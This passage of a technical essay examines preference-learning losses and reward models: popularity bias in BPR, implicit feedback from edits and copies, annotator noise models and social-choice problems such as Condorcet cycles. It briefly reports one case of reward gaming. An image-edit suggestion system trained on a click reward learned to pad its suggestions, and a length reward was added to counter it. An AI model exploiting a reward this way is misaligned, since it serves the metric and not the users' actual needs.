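The developer also has to choose τ, and accuracy suffers if it is too low or too high. One starting point is the share of all user-item pairs that appear in the data, which is 6.3% on the smaller MovieLens dataset. This is too low because it counts every false negative as a dislike. Liu and colleagues set τ to 0.3 on the same dataset when they sampled high-scoring unobserved items, and this higher value fits the concern about adaptive sampling.

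The correction assumes that the chosen items are a random sample of everything the user likes. This assumption fails if a service mostly shows popular items. Testing on held-out interactions can't reveal the problem, because they come from the same records as the training data.

### Exposure and popularity

Two novels might each appeal to half of a shop's 1,000 customers. If the shop shows the first to 80% of them and the second to 10%, regardless of taste, and customers buy whatever they see and like, 400 people will buy the first and 50 the second. If the purchases are independent, 20 people will buy both, leaving 380 who buy only the first and 30 who buy only the second.

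BPR can compare the novels only through the last two groups. A single ranking fitted to those groups' triples gives the first novel a probability of 380/410, or 0.927, of beating the second, when the true probability is 0.5.

A personalised model can depart from this ranking for individual customers, but popularity still shapes the features it learns. In matrix factorisation, a popular item's many buyers pull its features strongly towards those of the average user. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* reports that popular items therefore line up along one direction. In a model trained on MovieLens, an item's position along that direction correlated with its popularity at 0.99.

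An older remedy, inverse propensity scoring, divides each purchase by the probability that the customer saw the item. The first novel's 400 purchases become 400/0.8 = 500, and the second's 50 become 50/0.1 = 500. This works if the shop knows those probabilities. Researchers often have to guess them from popularity, and a small error in a small probability changes the weight greatly. On data from the online shop Tmall, the same paper found that a method of this kind lowered matrix factorisation's NDCG over the top 10 items from 0.049 to 0.030.

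### Fair sampling

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Collaborative Filtering with Fair Sampling*, avoid estimating exposure. (This is a different Liu from the one behind debiased pairwise learning.) For every triple in which one item beats another, they add a triple from a different user with the order reversed. In the earlier shop example, they would match (Ann, kettle, lamp) with (Ben, lamp, kettle).

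Their argument starts from a model of how purchases happen. The probability that user u chooses item i is

θ(u) × θ(i) × r(u, i)^(α + 1),

where r is the probability that the user likes the item. The θ's are higher for active users and popular items, and the constant α allows for people being more likely to come across things they like. Taking logarithms and subtracting one item from another removes θ(u), so a BPR triple widens

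log[θ(i) / θ(j)] + (α + 1) log[r(u, i) / r(u, j)].

The first term represents popularity and the second represents taste. The mirrored triple swaps i and j, so it pushes the popularity term in the opposite direction. The taste terms don't cancel in the same way because they belong to different users.

In BPR, the strength of each push depends on the current scores, although the proof assumes the two pushes are equal. If the model scores the kettle one point above the lamp for both customers, Ann's triple pushes with strength 0.269 and Ben's with 0.731. This imbalance helps because it pulls the kettle's general advantage back towards zero.

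For the two novels, mirroring adds 30 wins for the first and 380 for the second, so each has 410 and a single ranking gives them equal scores. But all of the second novel's wins come from the same 30 customers, whose choices, including any that reflect odd taste, now count almost 14 times each on average. An item that nobody has chosen, like the rug in Ann and Ben's shop, can't have a mirrored triple.

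The researchers tested the method on Kindle book reviews, check-ins from the location app Gowalla, and Yelp reviews. They built the test sets by sampling every item with equal probability, so that a model could not do well just by recommending popular items. The table shows NDCG over the top 20 recommendations, followed by the average popularity of the recommended items.

| Method | Kindle | Gowalla | Yelp |
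|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 0.117 (1,572) | 0.094 (3,703) | 0.039 (3,939) |
| BPR with inverse propensity scoring | 0.120 (1,156) | 0.094 (2,447) | 0.045 (2,489) |
| BPR with fair sampling | 0.138 (865) | 0.105 (1,140) | 0.055 (1,534) |

Fair sampling improved NDCG by 12% to 42% over plain BPR and cut the average popularity of recommended items by roughly half or more. The balanced test sets are a sensible way to separate taste from popularity, but they also favour a method that ignores popularity. A shop that wants to predict next month's sales might see a smaller gain or a loss.

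The sales would also have been the same if all 1,000 customers had seen both novels, and 40% had liked the first and 5% the second. Fair sampling would still score the novels equally, even though more customers liked the first. The researchers acknowledge that popularity often goes with quality, and suggest adjusting the sampling ratio. A developer would need a log of what the shop displayed, not just sales figures, to work out how far to adjust it.

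### Pairs taken from ordinary use

Developers can also build preference pairs for reward models without asking anyone to compare answers. Each source depends on an inference:

| Pair | Inference | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Edited answer over the original | People edit to improve | The edit may fix only one fault, or add a private detail that would be wrong for anyone else |
| Regenerated answer over the first one | Asking again means that the first answer was bad | The user may have wanted a second option, or given up after a worse one |
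| Highly voted forum answer over a lower one | Votes measure quality | Early answers have more time to collect votes, and jokes can beat correct answers |
| Human demonstration over a model's sample | People write better answers | The model may write better than the person, or the reward model may learn to spot human style |

Forum votes have the same exposure problem as shop purchases. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which takes its pairs from Reddit, reduces this problem by using only pairs in which the higher-voted comment was posted later and so had less time to collect votes.

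Demonstrations become less informative as models improve. When a model's samples are clearly worse than the human answer, it is usually right to infer that the human answer is preferred, but the comparison is easy. When the samples are about as good, the label is close to random, yet the loss still treats the human answer as certainly better.

### Learning from edits

Someone who edits an answer has presumably read it, so exposure is less of a concern. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, give a condition under which edits fit the Bradley-Terry model. When one of two answers is more likely under the best policy, people must change the other answer into it more often than the reverse, in proportion to how much more likely it is. An answer's score is then, up to scale, minus the amount of editing people are expected to do on it. The condition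 is strict because it requires people to turn better answers into worse ones at a particular rate.

They tested this with a simulated user, a language model with hidden preferences such as "bullet points" or "brief". It edited 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. In one version it fixed everything that went against its preferences, and in another it fixed only some of those things. The researchers then used DPO to train a smaller model on pairs from these edits, and measured how much editing the model's new answers needed, as a share of their length.

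Partial edits should hurt imitation more than comparison methods such as DPO, since a partly fixed answer is a poor example to copy but still better than the original. This fits the email results, where the remaining editing per word after training on partial edits was 0.45 with imitation and 0.34 with DPO, compared with 0.49 for the untrained model. With full edits of summaries, though, DPO did worse than no training, at 1.08 against 0.95, while imitation reached 0.54 and a combination of the two reached 0.21. DPO tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, so its poor result may be due more to the training method than to the edits.

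### Learning from copies and clicks

A developer can infer even less from a copied answer, because there may be no second answer to compare it with. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are in the habit of copying answers of that kind. People often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from a casual chat.

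Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate the probability that the user likes an answer and another to estimate the probability of acting on it. Suppose the first estimate is 0.6. If users copy 90% of the factual answers they like, the probability that they liked an uncopied one is

0.6 × 0.1 / (1 - 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.13.

If they copy only 10% of the chat answers they like, the same calculation gives 0.57. ImplicitRM uses these figures as soft labels in a cross-entropy loss on single answers, where a simpler method would label both answers 0.

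Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. But the copying data determine only the product of the two probabilities. A copying rate of 6% could mean that 60% of users like an answer and 10% of those copy it, or that 10% like it and 60% of those copy it. Both networks receive the same inputs, and their losses are identical except that the two estimates swap roles, so the copying data alone can't determine which network estimates which probability.

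The experiments used three data sets with explicit ratings and simulated which liked answers users would act on. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every uncopied answer 0 | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| BPR | 0.086 | 0.384 | 0.523 |
| BPR with inverse propensity scoring | 0.104 | 0.414 | 0.628 |
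| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The best of the other methods reached 0.279, 0.475 and 0.754, so ImplicitRM's lead was fairly small. R² also penalises BPR heavily for the arbitrary zero point of its scores. The correction mattered most when feedback was rare. On UltraFeedback, its advantage over labelling every uncopied answer 0 was about 0.65 when users acted on 10% of the answers they liked, and 0.10 when they acted on 90%.

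The gains carried over to reinforcement learning, where a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.838 on HarmBench, a safety test, when trained with the simple labels and 0.926 when trained with ImplicitRM. The researchers simulated the copying according to their own assumptions, so the results don't show how well the method would work with real users, who may copy a wrong answer to complain about it.

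A reward model for clicks can also favour features that have little to do with usefulness. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a system that suggests follow-up edits to an image. The researchers wrote ten pairs of suggestions that asked for the same edit, one plainly and one with unnecessary words. Their click reward model scored the padded version higher in all ten. When they trained the system on this reward alone, the average length of its suggestions grew from 11.9 to 17.0 characters, mostly through padding, so they added a separate reward to control length.

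## What do the losses assume about mistakes by the people who judge?

An annotator who has read both outputs can still pick the worse one, perhaps because she skimmed one of them or clicked the wrong button. Cross-entropy and BPR both allow for such mistakes, since the sigmoid never assigns zero probability to either choice. But the sigmoid also implies a particular error rate at every score difference, and real annotators may not err at those rates.

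### Where the sigmoid comes from

Sun and colleagues set out what must be true of annotators for the Bradley-Terry formula to hold. Every response has a true score that is the same for everyone. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the score of each of two responses and picks the one with the higher total, so her choice involves no chance. The difference between her biases on the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution.

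An annotator picks B only if her bias towards B is greater than d, which is A's true score minus B's. If these biases follow a standard logistic distribution, sigmoid(d) is the share of annotators whose bias is below d and who therefore pick A.

With three responses, A, B and C, the biases between each pair can all be logistic at once if the annotator's bias on each response is a separate draw from the same Gumbel distribution, the lopsided bell curve of the random utility model. The bias between A and C is the bias between A and B plus the bias between B and C. Two independent logistic variables don't add up to a logistic one, but Sun and colleagues argue that these two biases aren't independent, because both include the annotator's bias about B.

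The formula treats judgments as separate draws, so it assumes that an annotator's bias in one pair is unrelated to her bias in the next. This is a strong assumption, because an annotator who likes long answers will probably favour the longer answer in every pair.

The same formula follows whether the randomness comes from which annotator is chosen or from each annotator's own judgement. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, those 73 may always prefer A, or all 100 may waver, each picking A with probability 0.73. One judgement per person can't distinguish these cases, but asking everyone again could. In the first case all 100 would repeat their choice, and in the second only about 61% would (0.73² + 0.27²). The distinction matters because lasting differences between people call for a different remedy from random mistakes.

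### Gaussian noise

Louis Thurstone's 1927 model assumes normally distributed noise instead, which replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve. Sun and colleagues say they prefer the logistic version because it fits empirical data better and is mathematically convenient. The choice hardly matters in most comparisons, because the two curves never differ by more than 0.01 if the normal noise has a standard deviation of about 1.7.

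One careless click can do more damage under the rescaled Thurstone model, which assumes Gaussian noise, than under Bradley-Terry. When A scores six points above B, the probability that an annotator picks B is about 1 in 400 under Bradley-Terry and about 1 in 4,700 under Thurstone. If the annotator does pick B, the loss is 6.00 under Bradley-Terry and 8.46 under Thurstone. The gradient with respect to the score difference is 0.998 under Bradley-Terry, close to its limit of 1, but about 2.2 under Thurstone, where it keeps growing with the gap.

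Both models predict that mistakes are common in close comparisons and very rare in clear ones. Under Bradley-Terry, annotators pick the lower-scoring output 26.9% of the time when the gap in scores is 1, but only 0.005% of the time when it is 10. This is plausible for someone weighing two similar summaries, but much less plausible for someone who has stopped reading, since she is as likely to make a mistake on an easy pair as on a hard one.

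The scores also reflect how careless the annotators were. Both models fix the spread of the noise, so if annotators became twice as noisy, the best-fitting gaps between the scores of the same outputs would halve. A small gap may mean that two outputs are about equally good, or that the annotators weren't paying attention.

### The noise floor

Christiano and colleagues amended the formula because they thought that human raters have a constant probability of error, which doesn't fade as the gap in reward becomes extreme. They assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random. Half of those random answers favour A, so

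P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × sigmoid(d) + 0.05.

The prediction now stays between 0.05 and 0.95. This fixed chance of a random answer is a noise floor.

The floor has the largest effect when a label contradicts a wide score gap. Suppose the reward model scores A six points above B and the contractor picks B. Without the floor, the predicted probability of that pick is 0.0025 and the loss is 6.00. With the floor, the probability is 0.052 and the loss is 2.95. The gradient falls much further, from 0.998 to 0.043, so the label has almost no effect on the training step.

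With the floor, the push from a contradictory label peaks at about 0.63 when the gap is around 1.5, then fades as the gap widens. This amounts to assuming that a label contradicting a wide gap is a slip. The assumption is sensible if the reward model is right, but the correction is just as weak when the model is confidently wrong and the contractor is right. The risk is smaller early in training, when the gaps are usually small and most labels still have a strong effect.

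The floor doesn't limit the scores. If the contractor picks A, the loss keeps falling toward 0.051 instead of zero as d grows, so a developer still needs a penalty or early stopping to limit the scores.

### Label smoothing and flip correction

Label smoothing changes the label instead of the prediction. The winner's label goes from 1 to 0.95, and the loser's from 0 to 0.05. The loss on a single pair is then lowest at a predicted probability of 0.95, which corresponds to a gap of 2.94 between the two scores, so smoothing limits how far apart training pushes them.

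Another approach corrects the loss for a known rate ε of reversed labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the version for DPO, which works equally well for a reward model:

corrected loss = [(1 - ε) × loss on the recorded label - ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 - 2ε).

Let L be the loss on the true label and M the loss on its opposite. With probability 1 - ε the recorded label is right and the bracket is (1 - ε)L - εM. With probability ε it is wrong and the bracket is (1 - ε)M - εL. The M terms cancel in the average, leaving (1 - 2ε)L, and dividing by 1 - 2ε gives L. On average, training therefore proceeds as if no labels had been reversed. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, as it should, because labels with that error rate carry no information.

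The table applies each loss to the six-point gap, with ε at 0.05. The push is the size of the gradient in the direction of the annotator's pick. The last column shows the fitted value of sigmoid(d) when many annotators judge the pair and 73% pick A.

| Loss | Loss if the annotator picks B | Push towards B | Push towards A if the annotator picks A | Fitted preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 6.00 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.730 |
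| Label smoothing | 5.70 | 0.948 | -0.048 | 0.707 |
| Noise floor | 2.95 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.756 |
| Flip correction | 6.34 | 1.053 | 0.058 | 0.756 |

The noise floor and the flip correction make the same assumption about annotators. Someone who answers at random 10% of the time gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, in addition to any variation that Bradley-Terry already models. If 5% of labels are wrong in this way, a 73% vote understates the real preference, and both methods raise it to 75.6%.

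They treat individual labels very differently, though. The flip correction pushes the model slightly harder than plain cross-entropy does towards a label that is probably wrong, and relies on the other labels to balance this. It also keeps pushing towards labels that the model already predicts, and its loss has no lower bound. With one judgement per pair and a flexible network, the scores seem likely to keep growing, so I expect the correction to need strong regularisation.

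Smoothing moves the fitted preference the other way, to 0.707. If annotators do reverse some labels, the recorded vote is already too close to even, and smoothing brings it closer still. Smoothing makes more sense as a general way to discourage confident predictions than as a model of how people err.

### Errors that depend on the pair

All of these methods use the same error rate for every pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, but a developer rarely knows the rate for a particular dataset, let alone for each pair.

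Annotators' error rate might depend on which side of the screen holds the better output. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that two unequal error rates give the same expected loss as their average when the better output is equally likely to be on either side. If annotators miss the better output 20% of the time when it is on the left and 4% when it is on the right, training then behaves as if the rate were 12%. Shuffling the sides meets this condition, but it can't remove a bias towards long answers, because an answer has the same length on either side.

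In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025; not the Xu who wrote *ImageReward*) estimate a separate error rate, ε, for each pair. Their prediction is (1 - ε)p + ε(1 - p), where p is the Bradley-Terry probability. This is the noise floor with an ε that varies by pair. A logistic regression predicts ε from the lengths of the two answers, how improbable their wording is under a language model, and the current scores. At ε = 0.5 the pair has no effect on training, and above 0.5 the method reverses the label.

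Long, difficult answers probably do lead to more mistakes, so the idea is reasonable. Its weakness is that it relies on the model's own scores. When a label conflicts with the scores, either could be wrong, and a single judgement isn't enough to tell which. If the model has learned a bad habit, it might classify as errors the labels that would correct that habit.

### Simulated teachers

Nobody knows the true score of a real response, so it is hard to test how much each kind of error matters. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used programs as judges instead. Each program compared clips of simulated robots by their true reward, but had one fault. The researchers then trained robots on these choices with two standard algorithms and measured the true reward the robots earned.

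| Teacher | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more reward | Fairly good |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the rewards are close | Fairly good, and better than Oracle on a hard four-legged walking task |
| Skip | Declines to judge when both clips earn little | Fairly good, and better than Oracle on the same task |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its choices | Often poor |
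| Stoc | Chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities | Often poor |

The last row is the most informative for choosing a loss, because the Stoc teacher errs exactly as the cross-entropy loss assumes, and training still suffered. If the assumption about errors is correct, the scores will be right given enough comparisons. But each noisy choice carries less information than a clean one, so training needs more of them.

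Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing on a walking robot with the Mistake teacher, and the gains were marginal. They set the winner's label to 0.95, which allows for a 5% error rate, half the teacher's actual rate. They describe the smoothing as following Christiano and colleagues, who changed the prediction rather than the label. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the noise floor, which would have reduced the push from contradictory labels far more.

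### Summed reward or regret?

*B-Pref* also includes a short-sighted teacher, which gives the end of a clip more weight than the start. It chooses consistently, but the loss assumes that every step in the clip counts equally. A developer who trusted the loss would mistake the effect of this weighting for noise.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also judge clips by something other than the sum of the rewards in them. They propose regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

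regret = best total available from the start - (reward during the clip + best total available from the end).

Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination, each move has a reward of -1, and arriving has a reward of 50. The best total from the start is 45. In one clip the van moves two steps towards the destination, and in another it moves two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of -2, so the usual model predicts an even split. After the first clip the best remaining total is 47, so its regret is 45 - (-2 + 47) = 0. After the second it is 43, so the regret is 4. Applying the sigmoid to the difference in regret gives the first clip a 0.982 probability of being preferred, which is surely closer to what people would choose.

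Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game of this kind, with the rewards expressed in dollars, and asked them to compare clips. After removing subjects who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out choices, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more. They had collected some of the pairs purely to help the summed-reward model, so the comparison doesn't seem biased against that model.

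The improvement is modest. A loss of 0.57 means the regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model. When the researchers trained policies on the human choices, the regret model more often produced near-optimal policies with small datasets, and both models did well with large ones. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good play, which is doubtful in an unfamiliar task.

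The correction matters less for language models. Knox and colleagues show that the two models coincide when both clips start from the same state, have predictable transitions and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there, but not if the user will reply, because an answer that asks a useful question may receive little reward now and lead to a better answer later.

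### How often do people contradict themselves?

Repeated judgements would show how much people waver, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that widely used datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person. It gives examples from PRISM, a dataset that does. One annotator scored the same neutral answer about a celebrity 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, and another scored a reply that only repeated the prompt 47 and then 1. These cases were already known to be inconsistent, so they show how large the swings can be but not how common they are.

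*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rate for judges' mistakes. Ten people compared pairs of answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original judgement | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Stronger preferences were more stable, which fits Bradley-Terry, although a difference of this size could be chance in so small a sample. But people repeated their strong preferences less often than a low noise floor would suggest. If they erred on only 5% of clear comparisons, they should have repeated about 90% of those preferences. Some of the shortfall may come from people who called the pair a tie the second time, or who wanted something different three days later.

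Agreement between different people is easier to measure but harder to interpret, because people can disagree through error or through differences in taste. The agreement rate also depends heavily on ties. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs. They picked opposite winners in only 4.5% of pairs, so in most disagreements one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that two people agreed 56.0% of the time on a more subjective question, which of two arguments is more persuasive.

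In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to look for wrong labels in five public datasets. It flagged as suspicious 1.44% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% in HelpSteer, 6.09% in UltraFeedback, 38.97% in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers) and 47.77% in the Stanford Human Preferences data.

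I doubt that the last two figures are error rates, because if nearly half the labels were wrong, the data would be little better than coin flips. Pan and colleagues work with scores for single responses, but both datasets consist of comparisons, and a response that lost one comparison may well be better than a response that won another. A program that judges responses one at a time could therefore flag many labels as wrong even if every comparison were correct.

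Flagged labels can still be worth changing. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a reward model disagreed with, which made up 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a set of summary comparisons. Language models trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals. This suggests that the reversals fixed more errors than they introduced, though labels that one model agrees with may also be easier for another to learn.

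### Training on wrong labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models of two sizes on the results. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% reversed it was still above 61%. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed, and for the larger model, when about 33% were.

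Wu presents this as a hidden failure, since a developer who checks only accuracy would miss it, but a proper loss should behave roughly this way. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and someone reverses a fifth of the labels at random. The recorded share falls to 68% and the best-fitting score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. Given enough data, randomly reversing fewer than half of the labels shrinks the gaps without changing the order.

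With limited data, reversed labels also damage the order. Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of reversed labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. The models trained on reversed labels still gave their chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so you couldn't detect the problem from those scores.

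Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the reward signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Under Bradley-Terry, mistakes are most likely on close pairs, but annotators still get a close pair right at least half the time, whereas Wu reversed every one of these labels. The experiment therefore resembles a shared bias that decides close calls, such as a taste for confident wording, more than hesitation.

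A second experiment suggests that asking people to explain their choices won't catch many errors. Fifty participants each picked the better of two answers and then justified the pick. In four trials per person, the page secretly replaced their pick with the answer they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. A fluent justification is therefore poor evidence that an annotator had a settled preference, though the 91% isn't an error rate, because the original picks may still have been sound.

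As the share of reversed labels rose from 0% to 50%, the correlation between an answer's length and its score grew from 0.16 to 0.39. At 50%, the labels carry no information about quality, but the scores still weren't random. A reward model trained on such labels can rank answers by length.

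## What happens when people disagree or their preferences form a cycle?

An annotator who likes short answers and one who likes long answers will often pick different winners, and both would make the same choices again next week. Neither has made a mistake, so a better estimate of the error rate would not help. A pooled reward model, fitted to everyone's comparisons at once, gives each answer one score and treats such disagreement as random noise. BPR scores answers separately for each user, but it assumes that each user's preferences form a consistent order.

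### Three people and a circle

Suppose three people rank the same three answers:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | A | B | C |
| Eve | B | C | A |
| Flo | C | A | B |

Dan and Flo prefer A to B, Dan and Eve prefer B to C, and Eve and Flo prefer C to A. Every pair splits two to one, and the majority preferences form what voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Such a cycle can form even when each person's own preferences are consistent.

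No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. Each answer wins half of its votes, so the pooled fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even chance for every pair, with a loss of 0.693. A model that could predict each pair separately would give the majority's choice a probability of 2/3, with a loss of 0.637. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not close this gap.

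Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that randomness in training will probably leave one answer slightly ahead even when the answers should get equal scores. Reinforcement learning can then magnify the lead if the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak.

Giving each person their own scores removes the contradiction. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C match Dan's preferences, and similar scores work for Eve and Flo. But if Dan himself preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, his own scores would fail just as the pooled ones did.

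Rendle and colleagues designed BPR for data that cannot reveal a user whose preferences form a cycle. Every triple ranks an item the user chose above one they did not, so no chain of triples can lead back to where it started. A user's purchases therefore can neither contradict nor support BPR's assumption that preferences are transitive.

### What a pooled fit recovers

When people disagree but their preferences don't form a perfect cycle, a reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons still ranks the answers. Under certain conditions, it ranks them by average win rate, which is how often people prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that, with three options, gives two points for each first place and one for each second place.

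The proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* uses the slope of the loss. For one pair, the slope is the predicted probability that an answer wins minus its actual share of the votes. The slope with respect to one answer's score is therefore proportional to that answer's predicted average win rate minus its actual one. This slope is zero at the minimum, so the two rates are equal there. Raising a score raises the predicted win rate against every opponent, so the answer with the higher win rate must have the higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published the underlying equation by 1929.

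The result requires that there are enough comparisons to know the true vote on every pair, that each answer has its own score that can vary freely, and that the loss reaches its minimum at finite scores. It also requires the developer to draw both answers in a pair independently from the same distribution. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that an L2 penalty on the scores preserves the order.

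Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which this order conflicts with the majority's. Two of five people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third.

| | Borda points | Average win rate | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Blue | 6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Green | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Three of the five people rank blue first, but red gets the highest score. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives red a 57.6% chance of beating blue, but only 40% of the group prefer red to blue. If the developer removes green from the data, blue scores higher than red, although nobody has changed their mind about the two.

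Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a failure. The result can also be defended, since nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last. The Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable, and critics object that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. If a developer records only the majority's choice for each pair, answers are instead ranked by the number of majority contests they win, which puts blue first. Recording only the majority's choice also produced an overconfident score in the ten-person example, so it has a drawback even where it leads to a better winner.

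A real reward model can't set each answer's score independently, so it can rank two answers the wrong way round even when everyone agrees which is better. Suppose everyone prefers a 200-word answer to a 100-word one, and either of these to an 1,100-word one. If the score is a weight times the length, the two comparisons with the longest answer dominate the fit and make the weight negative. The 100-word answer then scores above the 200-word one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports a theorem that such failures exist for a broad class of losses when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. A richer network could learn the preference in this example, so the example shows a limit of restricted models more than a problem with voting.

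### When a strong minority loses

Suppose 70 people prefer A by one point each, and 30 prefer B by five points each. If one point means the same to everyone, B is better by 0.8 points on average. But if everyone chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, the first group picks A 73.1% of the time and the second group 0.7%, so A wins 51.4% of the votes and gets the higher score.

If the minority cared twice as much, A would still win 51.2% of the votes. The sigmoid is nearly flat at a gap of five points, so stronger feelings barely change what people pick. If people always picked the answer they preferred, A would win 70% however much the minority cared.

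The same vote could come from 100 people who all slightly prefer A. Comparisons therefore can't always reveal which answer has the higher average reward, even with unlimited data. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with only two people and two answers, any method's scores can be arbitrarily far from the average of the two people's rewards. A developer who cares how strongly people feel has to ask them or find another sign. One possible sign is how long people take to choose.

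### Near-copies of the same answer

The average win rate depends on which alternatives are in the data, so adding several versions of one answer can change the ranking. In the five-person example, suppose the developer adds three near-copies of blue, and people split evenly when comparing any two versions of blue. Red now has four opponents that beat it 60% of the time, and its average win rate falls from 0.7 to 0.52. All four versions of blue now rank above red, with an average win rate of 0.54 each.

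This could easily happen with language models, which often produce the same answer in slightly different words. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the usual fit with an L2 penalty is not robust to near-copies. Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies then split roughly the weight that one answer would have had alone. In the colour example, if red, green and the group of blues each had a third of the weight, red would return to the top. The weights prevent copies from affecting the result, but they don't turn the Borda count into a majority vote.

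The researchers tested this on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator with different preferences about food, art and romance. With the original data, an ordinary reward model gave descriptions about romance the highest average score, but after the researchers added near-copies, descriptions about art scored highest. The weighted version's average scores stayed roughly the same.

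The test covers one prompt with simulated annotators, and the researchers don't claim to know how often copies cause trouble in practice. Their method also needs a measure of distance between answers. Two answers that differ by the word "not" may be almost identical by such a measure but have opposite meanings.

### Can the data reveal hidden groups?

A developer's ability to find the groups behind a disagreement from pairwise comparisons depends largely on how many comparisons each person makes and whether the developer can tell which ones came from the same person. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that identifying the types of annotator is impossible with pairwise choices alone and requires rankings of at least three answers, but this is too strong as a general rule.

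Suppose half the people in one population rank A first, B second and C third, and the other half rank them in reverse. In a second population, everyone is indifferent and picks at random. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so if each person makes only one comparison, no amount of data can tell the two populations apart.

The two populations can be told apart if each person compares A with B and then B with C, without anyone ranking all three answers. In the divided population, everyone who picks A over B also picks B over C, whereas in the indifferent one only half of them do. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes similar results for models in which each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. One comparison per person cannot identify the mix of types in these models, but two can under mild structural conditions.

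In practice, the obstacle to finding groups of people with similar preferences may be how developers store the data. Many of InstructGPT's contractors must have judged hundreds of prompts each, but a developer can link one person's choices only if the data set records who made them. Even then, the comparisons concern different prompts, so the developer also needs a model of which features of an answer people care about.

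The distinction matters most to a developer who wants to avoid serving anyone badly. Suppose one answer is worth 2 points to everyone, and another is worth 3 points to half the people and 1 point to the rest. Both average 2 points. Someone who cares about fairness would probably choose the first, but may not be able to tell from single comparisons which is which.

### Models that can represent a cycle

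One response to cycles is to replace the single score with several numbers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each answer a vector, or list of numbers. In the simplest version, A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂). The log odds that people prefer A to B are

a₁b₂ - a₂b₁.

If the second number is always 1, this reduces to a₁ - b₁, the ordinary score difference. Bradley-Terry is therefore a special case.

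With both numbers free to vary, the formula can represent the three-person cycle exactly. One solution spaces A, B and C equally around a circle of radius 0.895. The log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are then each 0.693, which gives the majority's choice a probability of 2/3 in every pair. The loss is 0.637, the lowest possible. More complicated patterns need vectors with more than two numbers.

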